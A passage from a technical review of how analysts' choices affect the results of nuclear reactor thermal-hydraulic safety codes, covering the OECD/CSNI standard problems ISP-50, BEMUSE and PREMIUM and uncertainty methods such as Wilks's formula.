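Doubling the total resistance therefore lowers the flow by only about 21%. A coefficient for one place in the loop can be badly wrong without producing an obvious error in the flow.

Errors in coefficients at different places can also offset each other. In an invented example, one analyst assigns a coefficient of 10 to the hot side of a loop and 30 to the cold side, while another assigns 30 and 10. If the density and pipe width are the same everywhere, both models have a total of 40 and predict the same flow. At a given mass flow, the pressure loss is proportional to the coefficient divided by the density. If steam halves the density on the hot side, the effective totals become 50 and 70, so the models predict different flows even though both matched the same steady state.

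The LOBI calculations became less accurate once the test was under way. All the codes captured the general course of the test, but their calculated values were unsatisfactory, and most overestimated the flow. D'Auria and Galassi suspected several of the codes' models, including those for the separation of steam and water in horizontal pipes. They could not confirm or rule this out because the heat losses were uncertain and the data had other gaps.

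The experimenters had not fully specified how water circulated on the outer side of the steam generator tubes, which left room for interpretation. The teams' steady-state values for the flow there ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 kg per second. An error of 1 K in the average temperature on that side could change the heat transfer by about 10 kW, as much as the uncertainty in the heat losses.

Some differences between the input decks came from the codes. The CATHARE model had 331 cells, while the RELAP and ATHLET models had roughly 150. RELAP's numerical method discourages very short cells, a constraint CATHARE did not have. Only RELAP5/MOD2 had two users, and one same-code comparison is not enough to measure how much of the spread came from the analysts.

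### Separating the analyst from the code

Separating the two requires several teams to run each code. In the invented example below, six teams predict a peak cladding temperature that was measured at 1,150 K.

| Code | Predictions by three teams | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000, 1,050 and 1,100 K | 1,050 K |
| B | 1,075, 1,125 and 1,175 K | 1,125 K |

Each prediction can be written as

$$y_{ij}=m+b+c_i+u_{ij}$$

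where $m$ is the measured value, $b$ the error common to all the calculations, $c_i$ the additional error of code $i$, and $u_{ij}$ the deviation of team $j$ from the average for that code.

The teams with code A deviate from their average by −50, 0 and +50 K, and so do the teams with code B. The variance among analysts is therefore

$$s_u^2=\frac{(-50)^2+0^2+50^2}{3-1}=2{,}500\ \text{K}^2$$

which gives a standard deviation of 50 K.

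The averages for the two codes differ by 75 K, so their variance is 75²/2, or 2,812.5 K². Some of this comes from the analysts, because an average over three teams still contains a third of the variance among them. Subtracting that part leaves the variance due to the codes:

$$s_c^2=2{,}812.5-\frac{2{,}500}{3}\approx1{,}979\ \text{K}^2$$

The code component is the square root of this, about 45 K. The average of all six predictions is 1,087.5 K, so the common error is −62.5 K. This error is larger in magnitude than either of the other components, and analysts can find it only by comparing the predictions with the measurement.

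With only one team per code, nobody could separate the analyst component from the code component. If only the code A team with the highest prediction (1,100 K) and the code B team with the lowest (1,075 K) had taken part, code A would seem to predict higher temperatures than code B, although its predictions are 75 K lower on average.

Even six teams leave a lot of uncertainty. If the two codes were equally good and the analysts' deviations followed a bell curve, the averages would differ by at least 75 K about one time in seven. The common error also includes any measurement error.

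In real exercises, organisers do not assign teams to codes at random. Developers usually run their own code, and beginners as well as experts use widely distributed codes. If the most skilled analysts prefer code B, the calculation above counts some of their skill as a quality of the code. Having each team run both codes would help, but few teams know two codes equally well.

### Whether users dominate the result

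A 1995 CSNI report concluded from case studies and standard problems that users have a dominant effect on a system's predicted behaviour. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency repeated this conclusion in 1998. It added that many standard problems had shown that more advanced codes did not drastically reduce the user effect, although many people had expected them to.

There is good evidence that users have a large effect on results. Results from the same code varied widely in one exercise after another, even in ISP-20, where participants started from a ready-made input deck. Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues concluded from BEMUSE, the programme that recalculated the LOFT test, that the quality of results depends on users' skill, experience and knowledge, including knowledge of the method for estimating uncertainty. Kovtonyuk, in a doctoral thesis, identifies a separate user effect in uncertainty estimation.

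"Dominant" is a stronger claim, and the 1998 report gives no figures to support it. D'Auria and Galassi had pointed out in 1992 that work was still needed to determine how much of the disagreement came from poor use of the code and how much from the code itself. The claim is also more plausible for the spread between calculations than for their distance from the measurement. Individual choices tend to push results in different directions, so errors that most participants share are more likely to come from the codes, the specification or common habits. For example, participants in ISP-22 generally failed to predict the flow through the reactor circuit after emergency feedwater arrived, and those in ISP-27 generally underestimated the heat transfer in the core while the water boiled away.

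The main reply to the claim is that incomplete codes leave users with decisions that they can make differently. An analyst has to invent a loss coefficient because the code cannot calculate one, and represent a vessel as one-dimensional channels because the code accepts nothing else. Guidelines often leave such decisions open. According to the agency, experienced users can get around a code's known limitations by building their engineering knowledge into the input deck. A good result then depends partly on the analyst's knowledge, which the code would not supply to a beginner.

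Codes can also run on flawed input without reporting an error. The agency noted in 1998 that an analyst could set up an unqualified input deck for a whole power plant in a few weeks, using only the manuals, and it discouraged the practice. Such a model may still reproduce the plant's steady state, but the LOBI comparison showed that this is a weak test of the loss coefficients.

This reply seems right for many of the choices described above, but an analyst who enters a diameter that contradicts the drawings, or ignores a clear guideline, is still at fault. When two analysts make different choices that both fit the drawings, the guidelines and the available data, the difference between their results shows how much the code and the specification leave undetermined. A single analyst can measure this difference by trying both choices in the same input deck.

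Blaming users for all the scatter could also lead to the wrong remedy. If a code fixed every loss coefficient in advance, the analysts in the invented example might all get the same answer, eliminating the 50 K deviation between them. But if the fixed values were wrong, their answers would all contain the same error.

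## Reducing the differences between analysts

CSNI's main advice on user effects is in its 1998 report on good practice, which mostly covers how organisations should train analysts and check their work. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency based the report on earlier reports and a questionnaire answered by 11 organisations in eight countries, so the recommendations describe what experienced organisations already did and thought useful. The report does not measure how much each practice reduces the differences between analysts' results.

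### The fifteen recommendations

The recommendations cover four subjects.

| Subject | What CSNI recommends |
|---|---|
| Organisation and responsibility (6) | A culture of quality control, adequate resources, clear responsibility for policy, competent reviewers with enough time, individual accountability, good communication and documentation |
| Competence (4) | Training and specialist advice, user guidelines and full code documentation, learning from past performance, knowing how to show that a code suits a new application |
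| Checks and assessments (4) | Monitoring work against set standards, looking for common faults in the collected data, global mass and energy balances in the code output, audits that lead to corrections |
| Uncertainty (1) | Sensitivity studies and uncertainty analyses as part of plant calculations |

Much of this would suit any engineering office, but the emphasis on organisation makes sense because a reviewer who lacks time or authority cannot stop a faulty calculation. The agency also warns that a team of analysts must be large enough for its members to question each other, and must have enough permanent staff to answer questions about a plant's safety case years later.

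The recommendation on new applications is more specific to codes. The analyst first lists the physical phenomena expected in the accident and ranks them by importance. The analyst then checks the individual formulas for the important phenomena, and after that checks the whole code against integral tests. Finally, the analyst has to show that the results carry over from the test facility's size to the plant's.

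### How the main practices work

New analysts learn mostly by working with experienced ones. They simulate separate effects tests and integral tests with known results, and they run several sensitivity studies before they attempt a plant analysis. A supervisor can compare their results with the measurements and check whether they understand the code's limits. CSNI advises organisations to leave calculations with serious consequences to experienced users, with adequate review.

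Written guidelines help analysts make the same choices, such as how to divide a vessel into cells. Some are based on a wide range of experiments. Schultz (1993), in *International Code Assessment and Applications Program*, pooled 62 assessments of RELAP5 and TRAC-B to identify deficiencies in the codes, define user guidelines and list recommended nodalisations. The agency believes detailed guidelines help analysts avoid mistakes but don't replace training and experience.

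A frozen code version is one that nobody may change during a study. Without a frozen version, two runs of the same input deck could differ because a developer changed a formula between them. CSNI suggests freezing the method as well, so that all analysts have to describe the accident, justify their nodalisation and state their assumptions in the same form.

Analysts keep a notebook that traces every number in the input deck to its source, such as a drawing. If two sources disagree, the analysts explain their choice. An independent engineer then checks the notebook and the conversion of its numbers into the code's format. If an analyst gets one value in a thousand wrong, a deck of 5,000 values has five errors, and a checker who finds 80% of them leaves one. But a checker who uses the same faulty drawing as the analyst will not find the error that came from it.

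A preprocessor is a program that helps to build the input deck and tests it for inconsistencies, including in elevations, wall areas and masses. For example, the pipes of a closed loop must end at the height where they began. If an analyst enters pipes that rise by 10.0 metres in total but fall by only 9.8, the calculation contains a false driving pressure of

$$\rho g\,\Delta z\approx740\times9.8\times0.2\approx1{,}450\ \text{Pa}$$

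where $\rho$ is the density of hot water in kilograms per cubic metre. If natural circulation in the loop depends on a density difference of 80 kg per cubic metre over a height of five metres, the real driving pressure is only about 3,900 Pa. The error would noticeably change the flow, yet a program can find it by adding up one column of numbers.

Graphical interfaces can go further and stop users from selecting incompatible options. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proceedings of the OECD/CSNI workshop on transient thermal-hydraulic and neutronic codes requirements* (1997) reports that the workshop's 140 participants wanted codes to use such interfaces more. Interfaces don't replace expertise, which the participants also wanted to preserve.

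CSNI also wants analysts to record every sensitivity run. An analyst may try ten multipliers for the flow through a break and keep the one that fits best. Without a record of the other nine, a reviewer could mistake the result for a prediction.

### Costs of the remedies

All of this takes staff time, and some practices can also make results worse. Like a wrong coefficient fixed in the code, a wrong guideline increases the error that everyone shares. For a group of calculations, the typical distance from the measurement is

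$$\text{RMS error}=\sqrt{b^2+s^2}$$

where $b$ is the shared error and $s$ the standard deviation between analysts. Suppose that without guidelines $b$ is 20 K and $s$ is 50 K, which gives 54 K. Guidelines might cut $s$ to 10 K but raise $b$ to 60 K, which gives 61 K. The analysts would then agree five times as well and be slightly further from the truth.

This can happen when developers choose a nodalisation because it works for one accident. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns that they may do so without assessing how it affects other uses of the code. As a safeguard, it proposes requiring adequate models of the most important phenomena and telling users which nodalisation to use for plants.

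Strict guidelines can also prevent useful corrections. Experienced analysts adjust for known weaknesses in a code, and a rule against this would make their results more like a beginner's and possibly less accurate. CSNI advises a reasonable compromise, which is to allow deviations from the guidelines if the analyst justifies them. Reviewers can then judge the correction, and developers can learn where the code needs work.

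Corrections, if allowed, can turn into tuning. CSNI objects to unrealistic values for physical parameters because they lead to "getting the right answer for the wrong reasons". Errors that cancel in one accident may not cancel in another. The agency expects that, in the long term, better physical models and numerical methods will reduce user effects the most.

### ISP-50 and its two phases

ISP-50 began about ten years after these recommendations. It used ATLAS, a facility where the Korean institute KAERI simulates accidents in reactors such as the Korean APR1400. In the APR1400, emergency water enters the reactor vessel directly through its own injection lines and flows into the downcomer, the ring-shaped gap between the vessel wall and the core. KAERI simulated a break in one of these lines, with an opening half the line's cross-section. Steam from the core had to pass through the steam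 generators and the top of the downcomer to reach the break, while cold emergency water flowed down.

According to the final report, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *ATLAS Test, SB-DVI-09* (2012), the exercise aimed to find out how large user effects were in the blind phase and how far they would shrink in the open phase, once participants had the data. It therefore tested the effect of knowing the result rather than the effect of the 1998 practices.

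Thirteen organisations submitted 17 blind calculations. For the open phase, *OECD International Standard Problem ISP-50 on the ATLAS DVI Line Break Test* (Choi, Baek and colleagues, 2011) reports that 11 organisations submitted 16 calculations using seven codes. However, its results list 14 organisations from 11 countries, so the 11 is probably a count of countries.

The table lists the lowest and highest results in each phase, with times counted from the opening of the break. The error score is $AA_{\text{tot}}$, the weighted average from the Fourier method, calculated for the first 2,000 seconds.

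| Result | Measured | Blind phase | Open phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulators begin to inject | 468 s | 224–684 s | 399–508 s |
| The same, RELAP5 and its variants only | 468 s | 332–456 s | 399–475 s |
| First steam safety valve opens | 24 s | 27–52 s | 6–64 s |
| Error score | – | 0.196–0.672 | 0.201–0.379 |

The range of calculated times for the accumulators shrank by about three quarters after the blind phase, and the standard deviation fell from 131 to 30 seconds. Thirteen calculations have the same label and a usable time in both phases, and they include the highest and lowest values both times, so a change of participants does not explain this. Twelve of the 13 moved closer to the measurement. The average of all the calculations hardly changed, from 463 to 461 seconds, so the errors in the blind phase had mostly cancelled out.

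This result was probably one of the easiest to improve. The reactor pressure determines when the accumulators inject, so anyone who matches the measured pressure also gets the injection time roughly right.

The range for the safety valve grew in the open phase, when all 16 calculations simulated the valve opening, compared with only eight of the 17 blind ones. Both extremes of the open range came from organisations with no blind value for this event, so the wider range does not mean that the calculations got worse.

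The error scores improved less than the accumulator times. Of the 12 calculations with scores in both phases, eight improved and four got slightly worse, including the three that had been best in the blind phase. The average improvement was 12%, or 9% without the largest one. Still, all 16 open calculations met the usual acceptance criterion of an error score below 0.4, compared with eight of the 15 blind calculations that have published scores.

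### Why the open calculations were better

Some participants corrected mistakes that they could have found without the experimental results. KAERI had given participants the actual test conditions before the blind deadline, including a table of the core power over time, but most of the blind calculations did not match that table. The Czech institute NRI started with 1.58 kg of feedwater per second in one steam generator instead of the specified 0.43. The Korean company KOPEC started with water leaving the core 21 K too cold. In the open phase, both values were close to the test conditions. An independent check of the input deck and the steady state should catch errors of this size, so these cases support CSNI's advice.

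Other improvements came from tuning. Choi and colleagues suggest that most participants used their experience to adjust parameters and nodalisations until the calculations fitted better. The Nuclear Energy Agency calls adjustments to the break flow multiplier undesirable and recommends work on the codes' break flow models instead. No one can say how much of the improvement came from each source, because participants changed several things at once. For example, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed different versions of its code TRACE for the two phases.

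Analysts also still disagreed about whether to include the extra core power that made up for heat lost through the facility's walls. The American regulator included it in the blind phase and left it out in the open phase, while the Korean company KNF did the reverse. A guideline or the specification could easily settle this sort of choice.

Knowing the data did not help much where the codes lacked the necessary physics. In the experiment, the cold emergency water mixed quickly with the hot water in the downcomer. *Lessons learned from the 50th OECD International Standard Problem Based on ATLAS* (Choi, Baek and colleagues, 2011) reports that almost all participants failed to reproduce this mixing. Most calculated a lasting temperature difference between one side of the downcomer and the other. The American regulator did better with a three-dimensional model of the vessel. Better training for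 users of one-dimensional models would probably not have fixed this error.

Participants also shared an error in geometry. Eleven of the 16 open models gave the outer side of the steam generators a volume about 12% below the measured 1.33 cubic metres. These models used several codes, but six had exactly the same volume, 1.1706 cubic metres. The six probably took it from a common source, perhaps a document that defined the volume differently. Only the comparison with the measured volume revealed the discrepancy.

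### How far users of the same code still differed

*A Summary of 50th OECD/NEA/CSNI International Standard Problem Exercise (ISP-50)* (Choi, Baek and colleagues, 2012) reports "great user effects" in the blind phase. In the open phase, the size of the user effect depends on which calculations count as using the same code. Scores for RELAP5 and its variants ranged from 0.201 to 0.372, nearly as wide a range as for all the codes together. But the worst score came from KOPEC, which used a modified version, and the best came from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, whose calculation stopped after about 1,500 seconds. The other three scored between 0.262 and 0.302, even though one of their models had 823 cells and another only 256.

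The accumulator times show a similar improvement. Three organisations used the standard version, RELAP5/MOD3.3, in both phases. Their times differed by up to 77 seconds in the blind phase and 42 seconds in the open phase.

Calculations with similar error scores can still differ greatly, however. Each of the four pipes from the steam generators to the pumps has a low section where water can collect and block the steam. In the experiment, steam cleared two of these sections after 190 seconds and another after 1,236 seconds, while the last stayed blocked. Two participants used TRACE in the open phase, with different patches. The Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm calculated that steam would clear only the section that stayed blocked in the experiment. The American regulator calculated that it would clear the other three, but all at 188 seconds. Their error scores were almost the same,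 0.353 and 0.348.

KAERI and the Korean institute KEPRI, which both used MARS-KS, also disagreed about these sections. KAERI correctly predicted that one would stay blocked, whereas KEPRI predicted that all four would clear at once. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, the time of the first clearing matters for safety, but which sections clear does not seem to. The two calculations agreed on the time of the first clearing to within two seconds, and both put it about 20 seconds too early.

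### Evidence on shared inputs

ISP-50 was not a controlled test of good practice, because participants in both phases chose their own nodalisations and nobody compared teams that followed the 1998 recommendations with teams that did not. Two older exercises came closer to testing the effect of a common starting point. ISP-20 supplied a ready-made input deck, but results still scattered. ISP-41 supplied shared rate constants, but gained only one acceptable submission. Neither exercise had a separate group without the shared inputs, and each used them for only part of the problem or let users change them.

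The blind-then-open design remains in use. Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) compare blind and open calculations of another small break at ATLAS in *Sixth ATLAS Domestic Standard Problem (DSP-06)*. CSNI's numbered series has also continued past ISP-50. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Progress in NEA working group analysis of experiment on multiple steam generator* describes a July 2025 meeting on ISP-52, which concerns the rupture of several steam generator tubes.

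To measure the effect of a common guideline, organisers could randomly assign half of the teams using the same code version to follow it. Both groups would calculate the same experiment without seeing the measurements. The organisers would then compare the spread of results within each group and the distance of each group's average from the measured value, since a guideline could reduce the spread but make the average less accurate.

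## Asking each analyst for an uncertainty range

In most standard problems, each participant submits one best-estimate curve for each quantity, and the measurement shows how far off the curve was. A plant calculation has no measurement to compare with, so the analyst also has to estimate how wrong the prediction could be. Since the 1990s, CSNI has run several exercises in which participants submit a range as well as a single prediction, and the ranges have also differed widely.

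### How to judge a range

Suppose three analysts each predict a peak cladding temperature of 1,050 K, and the measured value is 1,100 K. All three predictions are off by 50 K, but the analysts gave different uncertainty ranges: 1,040 to 1,060 K for the first, 980 to 1,120 K for the second and 600 to 1,600 K for the third. The first range misses the measurement, so that analyst was overconfident. The second contains it and is narrow enough to be useful. The third also contains it but extends well past 1,473 K (1,200 °C), a common regulatory limit, so it would not help anyone decide whether the cladding stays cool enough.

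The French institute IRSN developed scores for these two properties. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Post-BEMUSE Reflood Model Input Uncertainty Methods (PREMIUM) Benchmark* (2017) calls them "informativeness", which depends on the width of the range, and "calibration", which depends on how close the predictions are to the measured values. Neither score means much alone, because an analyst can always include the measured value by giving a wide enough range.

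A single hit or miss is also weak evidence, since even a well-calibrated 90% range should miss the measured value one time in ten. Over 20 independent measurements, an analyst with well-calibrated 90% ranges would miss about twice, and the chance of six or more misses is only about 1%. Having 20 analysts calculate one experiment is a weaker test, because if they share an error, many of them will miss together.

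### Two ways to produce a range

Most methods start from the inputs. The analyst lists the uncertain ones, such as the conductivity of the fuel or a multiplier on a heat transfer formula, and gives each a probability distribution. Running the code many times with different input values then produces a spread of results that reflects how strongly the inputs affect them. An input deck for a plant can contain around 100,000 values, but Kovtonyuk and colleagues note that analysts vary only several tens of them.

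The Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase VI Report* (2011) traces this approach to an American method called CSAU (Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty), first demonstrated in 1989 on a large-break LOCA. Experts ranked the physical phenomena and used the ranking to select fewer than ten inputs. The analysts ran the code roughly 100 times, changing the inputs one at a time, two at a time and so on, and fitted a polynomial to the results. They then evaluated the polynomial for about 50,000 random combinations of inputs, which takes almost no computer time. In 1994 the German institute GRS proposed a simpler procedure that draws all the inputs at random for every run of the code and needs no polynomial. Most participants in the later exercises used it.

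The University of Pisa starts from the code's past errors instead. Its analysts simulate many experiments related to the accident, record how far each result was from the measurement, and apply the same errors to the plant calculation. Kovtonyuk and colleagues require the analyst to divide the plant into cells by the same rules as the test facilities, and to show that the calculated plant behaviour is consistent with a qualified experiment.

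The advantage of Pisa's method is that past errors reflect everything that went wrong, including what nobody anticipated. But the method does not show where an error came from, and it assumes that errors measured in small facilities also hold for a full-size plant. If errors happened to cancel in the experiments, the recorded error is too small. The method also takes a lot of work to set up. *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011) reports that only Pisa had the necessary database, and only for the codes CATHARE and RELAP5.

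### Why 59 runs can be enough

The GRS procedure uses a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. Suppose an analyst wants an upper bound on the peak cladding temperature. The distributions of the inputs imply a distribution of calculated temperatures, and $T_{95}$ is the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows $T_{95}$, but each random run has a 95% chance of falling below it. If the runs are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fall below it is $0.95^n$. The chance that the hottest run is above $T_{95}$ is therefore

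$$1-0.95^n$$

The chance that at least one run falls in the hottest 5% of all possible runs is 0.949 for 58 runs and 0.952 for 59. So after 59 runs the analyst can take the highest calculated temperature as the bound and be 95% confident that at least 95% of all possible runs would stay below it. Analysts call this a 95%/95% bound.

The number of runs the formula requires does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain. Fifty-nine random runs give the same kind of bound for ten inputs or for fifty, whereas trying three values of each of ten inputs in every combination would take 59,049 runs. The formula also works for any shape of distribution, as long as the calculated temperature varies continuously.

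For a range with two ends, the analyst can use the lowest and the highest of $n$ runs. At least 95% of possible runs lie between them with a confidence of

$$1-0.95^n-n\times0.05\times0.95^{n-1}$$

which first reaches 95% at 93 runs. The same formula applies if the analyst uses the second-highest run as a one-sided upper bound.

That second use helps when runs crash. A crashed run gives no temperature, but that temperature may well have been high, so leaving the run out could make the bound too low. If one of 93 runs fails, the analyst can assume that it would have been the hottest and use the highest temperature from the other 92 as the bound. Glaeser and colleagues also warn that the input values must be chosen by simple random sampling. Schemes that spread the values evenly over each input's range, such as Latin hypercube sampling, break the independence that the derivation assumes.

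A bound from 59 runs also varies a lot from one set of runs to the next, because it depends on a single extreme result. If the possible results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 K, the highest of 59 runs will lie about 82 to 157 K above the average in nine out of ten cases. Two analysts with the same code, input deck and distributions could easily report bounds 50 K apart. With 181 runs, the analyst can use the fifth-highest result, and that range narrows to about 82 to 115 K. Glaeser and colleagues advise 150 to 200 runs, especially if the bound is close to a regulatory limit.

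However, more runs cannot correct the assumptions. The 95% refers to results the code could produce with the chosen inputs and distributions, and the real value may lie outside them. If the code omits a process that would heat the cladding by another 80 K, the temperatures from all 59 runs are 80 K too low, and so is the bound. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2023 guidance divides simulation errors into three classes: uncertain inputs, numerical approximation (for example, from the size of the cells) and the form of the model. Random sampling of the inputs covers only the first class, and only the inputs on the analyst's list.

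### The Uncertainty Methods Study

CSNI's first comparison of such methods grew out of a 1994 workshop where specialists presented eight. The comparison, called the Uncertainty Methods Study, ran from May 1995 to June 1997 with five organisations. GRS, the French institute IPSN (later part of IRSN) and the Spanish company ENUSA used random sampling and Wilks's formula. The British company AEA Technology set a range for each input and looked for combinations that gave extreme results, without using statistics. Pisa extrapolated from past errors, once for RELAP5 and once for CATHARE.

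All five calculated the small-break test at the Japanese facility LSTF that had already served as ISP-26. Together they ran their codes about 340 times. Their ranges were similar for the pressure and the mass of water in the reactor circuit but differed significantly for the peak cladding temperature, the same pattern that single predictions had shown.

The 2011 BEMUSE report says the ranges contained the measured data, while the 2023 guidance adds "with some exceptions". The test was fairly easy because the ISP-26 data were available beforehand.

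The differences had several causes. The single predictions at the centre of the ranges varied in accuracy, and participants had modelled the facility differently. They had also chosen different ranges and probability distributions for their inputs. Pisa's method avoids choosing these by extrapolating from past errors, but the analyst still has to decide which errors to include. Its two applications differed, possibly because Pisa had used ten experiments for RELAP5 and only five for CATHARE.

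### BEMUSE and the LOFT test

The next exercise, BEMUSE, ran from 2004 to 2010. Its participants first recalculated LOFT test L2-5, the experiment from ISP-13, and then gave uncertainty ranges for their predictions. Eleven participants submitted ranges, but one submission arrived too late for the analysis. Of the other ten, all but Pisa used random sampling with Wilks's formula.

The organisers let participants choose which inputs to vary. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, they made this decision "without a real discussion", although there were arguments for it. A common list might have left out something important, and no single list of model parameters would have suited every code, because different codes contain different formulas. Free choice also showed how analysts choose inputs without instructions.

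Each participant submitted a lower bound on the 5th percentile and an upper bound on the 95th, both with 95% confidence. Such a range should include at least 90% of the results that the analyst's assumptions allow. In a large-break LOCA the cladding temperature can peak twice, so participants gave a range for each peak.

| Quantity | Width of the ranges | Ranges that contained the measurement |
|---|---|---|
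| First temperature peak | 138–471 K | 9 of 10 |
| Second temperature peak | 127–599 K | 9 of 10 |
| Start of accumulator injection | 0.7–15.5 s | 6 of 10 |
| Complete rewetting of the core | 10 s to more than 78 s | 10 of 10 |

In total, 34 of the 40 ranges (85%) contained the measurement. That is not far below 90%, but the participants knew the measurements in advance, and one of the 34 ranges only just reached the measured value.

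The ranges differed in width much more than the success rate would suggest, and for the second peak the widest was almost five times as wide as the narrowest. The code was not the main reason for these differences. The Polytechnic University of Catalonia (UPC) and the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS) both used RELAP5/MOD3.3, but UPC's range for the first peak was among the narrowest and KINS's was the widest. UPC's range was also the one that missed, because it was narrow and UPC's central prediction was the highest. KINS attributed its very low lower bound to a single input, the maximum conductance of the gap between fuel and cladding, which it had set too high.

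An accurate central prediction did not mean a narrow range either. KAERI's calculation had the best Fourier score in the earlier phase of BEMUSE, but KAERI gave the widest range for the second peak. The Swiss Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) gave the narrowest range, and its upper bound was below the measured temperature.

The four ranges that missed the measured time of accumulator injection all ended too early. In several of the central calculations, the pressure fell too fast. If the inputs that an analyst varies have little effect on such an error, the whole range shifts with the central prediction. Pisa's range was by far the widest, at 15.5 seconds, mainly because its method allows separately for errors in timing. It contained the measurement but gave little information about when injection would start.

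Participants also differed in how they handled errors that their lists of inputs did not cover. The French CEA widened the ranges of some core parameters because its three-dimensional model divided the core into fewer layers than the model it had used to derive those ranges. KINS added a correction directly to the result for processes that its code modeled poorly, such as emergency water bypassing the core. Both approaches are reasonable, but Wilks's formula does not determine how large such allowances should be.

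### The same changes with different effects

Agreeing on the inputs and their ranges would not have removed all the differences. In the earlier phase of BEMUSE, the organisers proposed changing up to 15 inputs one at a time, mostly by the same amount for every participant. The changes in peak cladding temperature ran from −93 to +695 K in GRS's calculations and from −84 to +270 K in CEA's. In a few cases, participants disagreed about the direction of the change. For example, IRSN and PSI found that changing the fuel's conductivity moved the peak temperature in the opposite direction to what the other participants found.

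One odd result arose because GRS had mistakenly entered the maximum gap conductivity where the instructions asked for the minimum. Many of the proposed changes were unrealistically large, such as reducing the fuel's conductivity to 40% of its normal value, and they took the codes into conditions for which nobody had tested them. Realistic changes would probably have produced less disagreement. The comparison still shows that the effect of an input depends on the code and the nodalisation as well as the size of the change.

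### BEMUSE and the full-size plant

BEMUSE moved on to a large-break LOCA at Zion, a full-size American plant. Because the ranges for LOFT had differed so much, CEA, GRS and UPC drew up a common list of 20 inputs with a range and a distribution for each. For instance, the list allowed the power after shutdown to vary by 8% either way, and the conductivity of the fuel by 10%, or by 20% at temperatures above 2,000 K. The organisers strongly recommended the list, but some participants did not use all of it. Participants still had to choose their own ranges for the formulas inside their codes.

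Fourteen participants submitted ranges for the peak cladding temperature. All 14 ranges overlapped only between 1,221 and 1,238 K, a span of 17 K. If the true value is outside that span, at least one participant's range does not contain it. One such miss would not be surprising among 14 separate 90% ranges, so the small overlap alone does not show that the ranges were too narrow. Nobody can say which ranges were right, because this was a computational benchmark with no real accident to compare them with.

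Glaeser and colleagues give two reasons for the small overlap. The central predictions already differed by 141 K, from 1,185 to 1,326 K, and Gidropress, PSI and the Japanese organisation JNES varied only the inputs on the common list, leaving out the uncertainty of the code's own formulas. That omission matters because two of the five most influential inputs across all participants were such formulas, one for the heat flow at which the liquid film on the rods breaks down and one for heat transfer once steam covers them. The other three were the fuel's conductivity, the containment pressure and the power after shutdown, all of which were on the list.

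Glaeser and colleagues judge the methods "mature for application", including in licensing, but write that the differences raise concerns about the validity of the results. They add that nobody should expect 14 calculations to give the same range, because participants differ in experience. These judgements are compatible if "methods" means the statistics. Wilks's formula is correct, but the bound it gives depends on the distributions the analyst supplies. In BEMUSE, some participants set important input ranges too narrowly, relying more on their own judgement than on comparisons with experiments. Kovtonyuk (2014), in *Development of Methodology for Evaluation of Uncertainties*, calls the resulting differences the "uncertainty methodology user effect".

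The differences between ranges also did not shrink with time. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that the widths of the ranges for cladding temperature varied as much in BEMUSE as they had in the Uncertainty Methods Study about ten years earlier. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different accidents.

### PREMIUM and the move to a second facility

One remedy for input ranges set by judgement is to derive them from experiments. CSNI tested this in PREMIUM, which began in 2012 with 16 organisations. It focused on reflooding, the stage of a LOCA in which emergency water rises through the hot core.

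Deriving input ranges means working backwards from measured results. For each experiment $i$, the analyst writes

$$y_{\text{exp},i}=y_{\text{calc}}(\lambda_i,x_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

where $y_{\text{exp},i}$ is the measured result, $x_i$ stands for the known test conditions and $\varepsilon_i$ is the measurement error. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ scales one of the code's formulas, such as the one for heat transfer to steam. The analyst looks for the values of $\lambda$ that would make the code match the experiments, and their scatter indicates how uncertain the formula is.

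Participants used one test at a facility called FEBA to choose the most influential parameters, then derived ranges for those parameters from six FEBA tests. They checked the ranges by recalculating the same six tests with them. They also used the ranges to calculate tests at another facility, PERICLES, without seeing the measurements.

For FEBA, most participants' ranges contained the measurements, although the widths of the ranges varied a lot. For PERICLES, the share of measurements inside the ranges was clearly lower and far from what it should have been. The Nuclear Energy Agency attributes this to significant differences between the two facilities and their tests. A full-size plant also differs from the facilities that analysts use to set their ranges, so the PERICLES result matters more than the good FEBA result.

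One reason for such failures is that the range for one parameter depends on which other parameters the analyst estimated with it. In an invented example, a code's temperature is 30 K off in the first facility only because parameter B is wrong by 10%. The analyst has left B off the list and varies only parameter A. In this facility, a 1% change in either parameter moves the temperature by 3 K, so correcting A by 10% matches the data, and the analyst concludes that A was wrong by that much. In the second facility, a 1% change moves the temperature by 1 K for A and 5 K for B. The analyst therefore allows for an error of 10 K, but the actual error is 50 K.

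Some participants also recalibrated their codes by shifting a parameter's central value to fit FEBA, as well as estimating its range. A few of their ranges were narrower than the accuracy of the measurements. Participants who compared both options got better results for PERICLES without recalibration. Recalibration therefore carries the same risk as tuning in an open standard problem.

The results depended more on the method of estimating the ranges than on the code. Even participants who used the same method and the same version of the same code produced significantly different ranges, because they had chosen different parameters, input decks and measured quantities to match. In PREMIUM, analysts used their judgement to select data and parameters instead of to set the size of each range.

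Kovtonyuk, who took part for Pisa, developed a procedure that uses the Fourier method to find how far a parameter can be changed before the calculation differs too much from an experiment. In blind calculations of many reflood tests at several facilities, most of the resulting ranges contained the measured peak temperature. That is more encouraging than PREMIUM's overall result for PERICLES. However, the measured peak was compared only with the top of each range, so a range could not fail for being too wide.

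### Whether guidance narrows the differences

The Nuclear Energy Agency blamed PREMIUM's poor results largely on the analysts' lack of common practices. Specialists from ten organisations wrote guidance in a project called SAPIUM, which ran from 2017 to 2019, and the agency published their report in 2023.

SAPIUM divides the work into five parts. The analyst specifies the problem and the results that matter, then assembles experiments and judges whether they suit the problem. Next, the analyst chooses the code, nodalisation and uncertain parameters, and uses some of the experiments to derive ranges for the parameters. Finally, the analyst tests the ranges on other experiments. The guidance requires reasons for every choice, so that a reviewer can see why an analyst left out an experiment or a parameter. It doesn't prescribe one statistical method, and it leaves some questions open, such as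 how to account for the difference in scale between small facilities and a plant, and how good the final test has to be.

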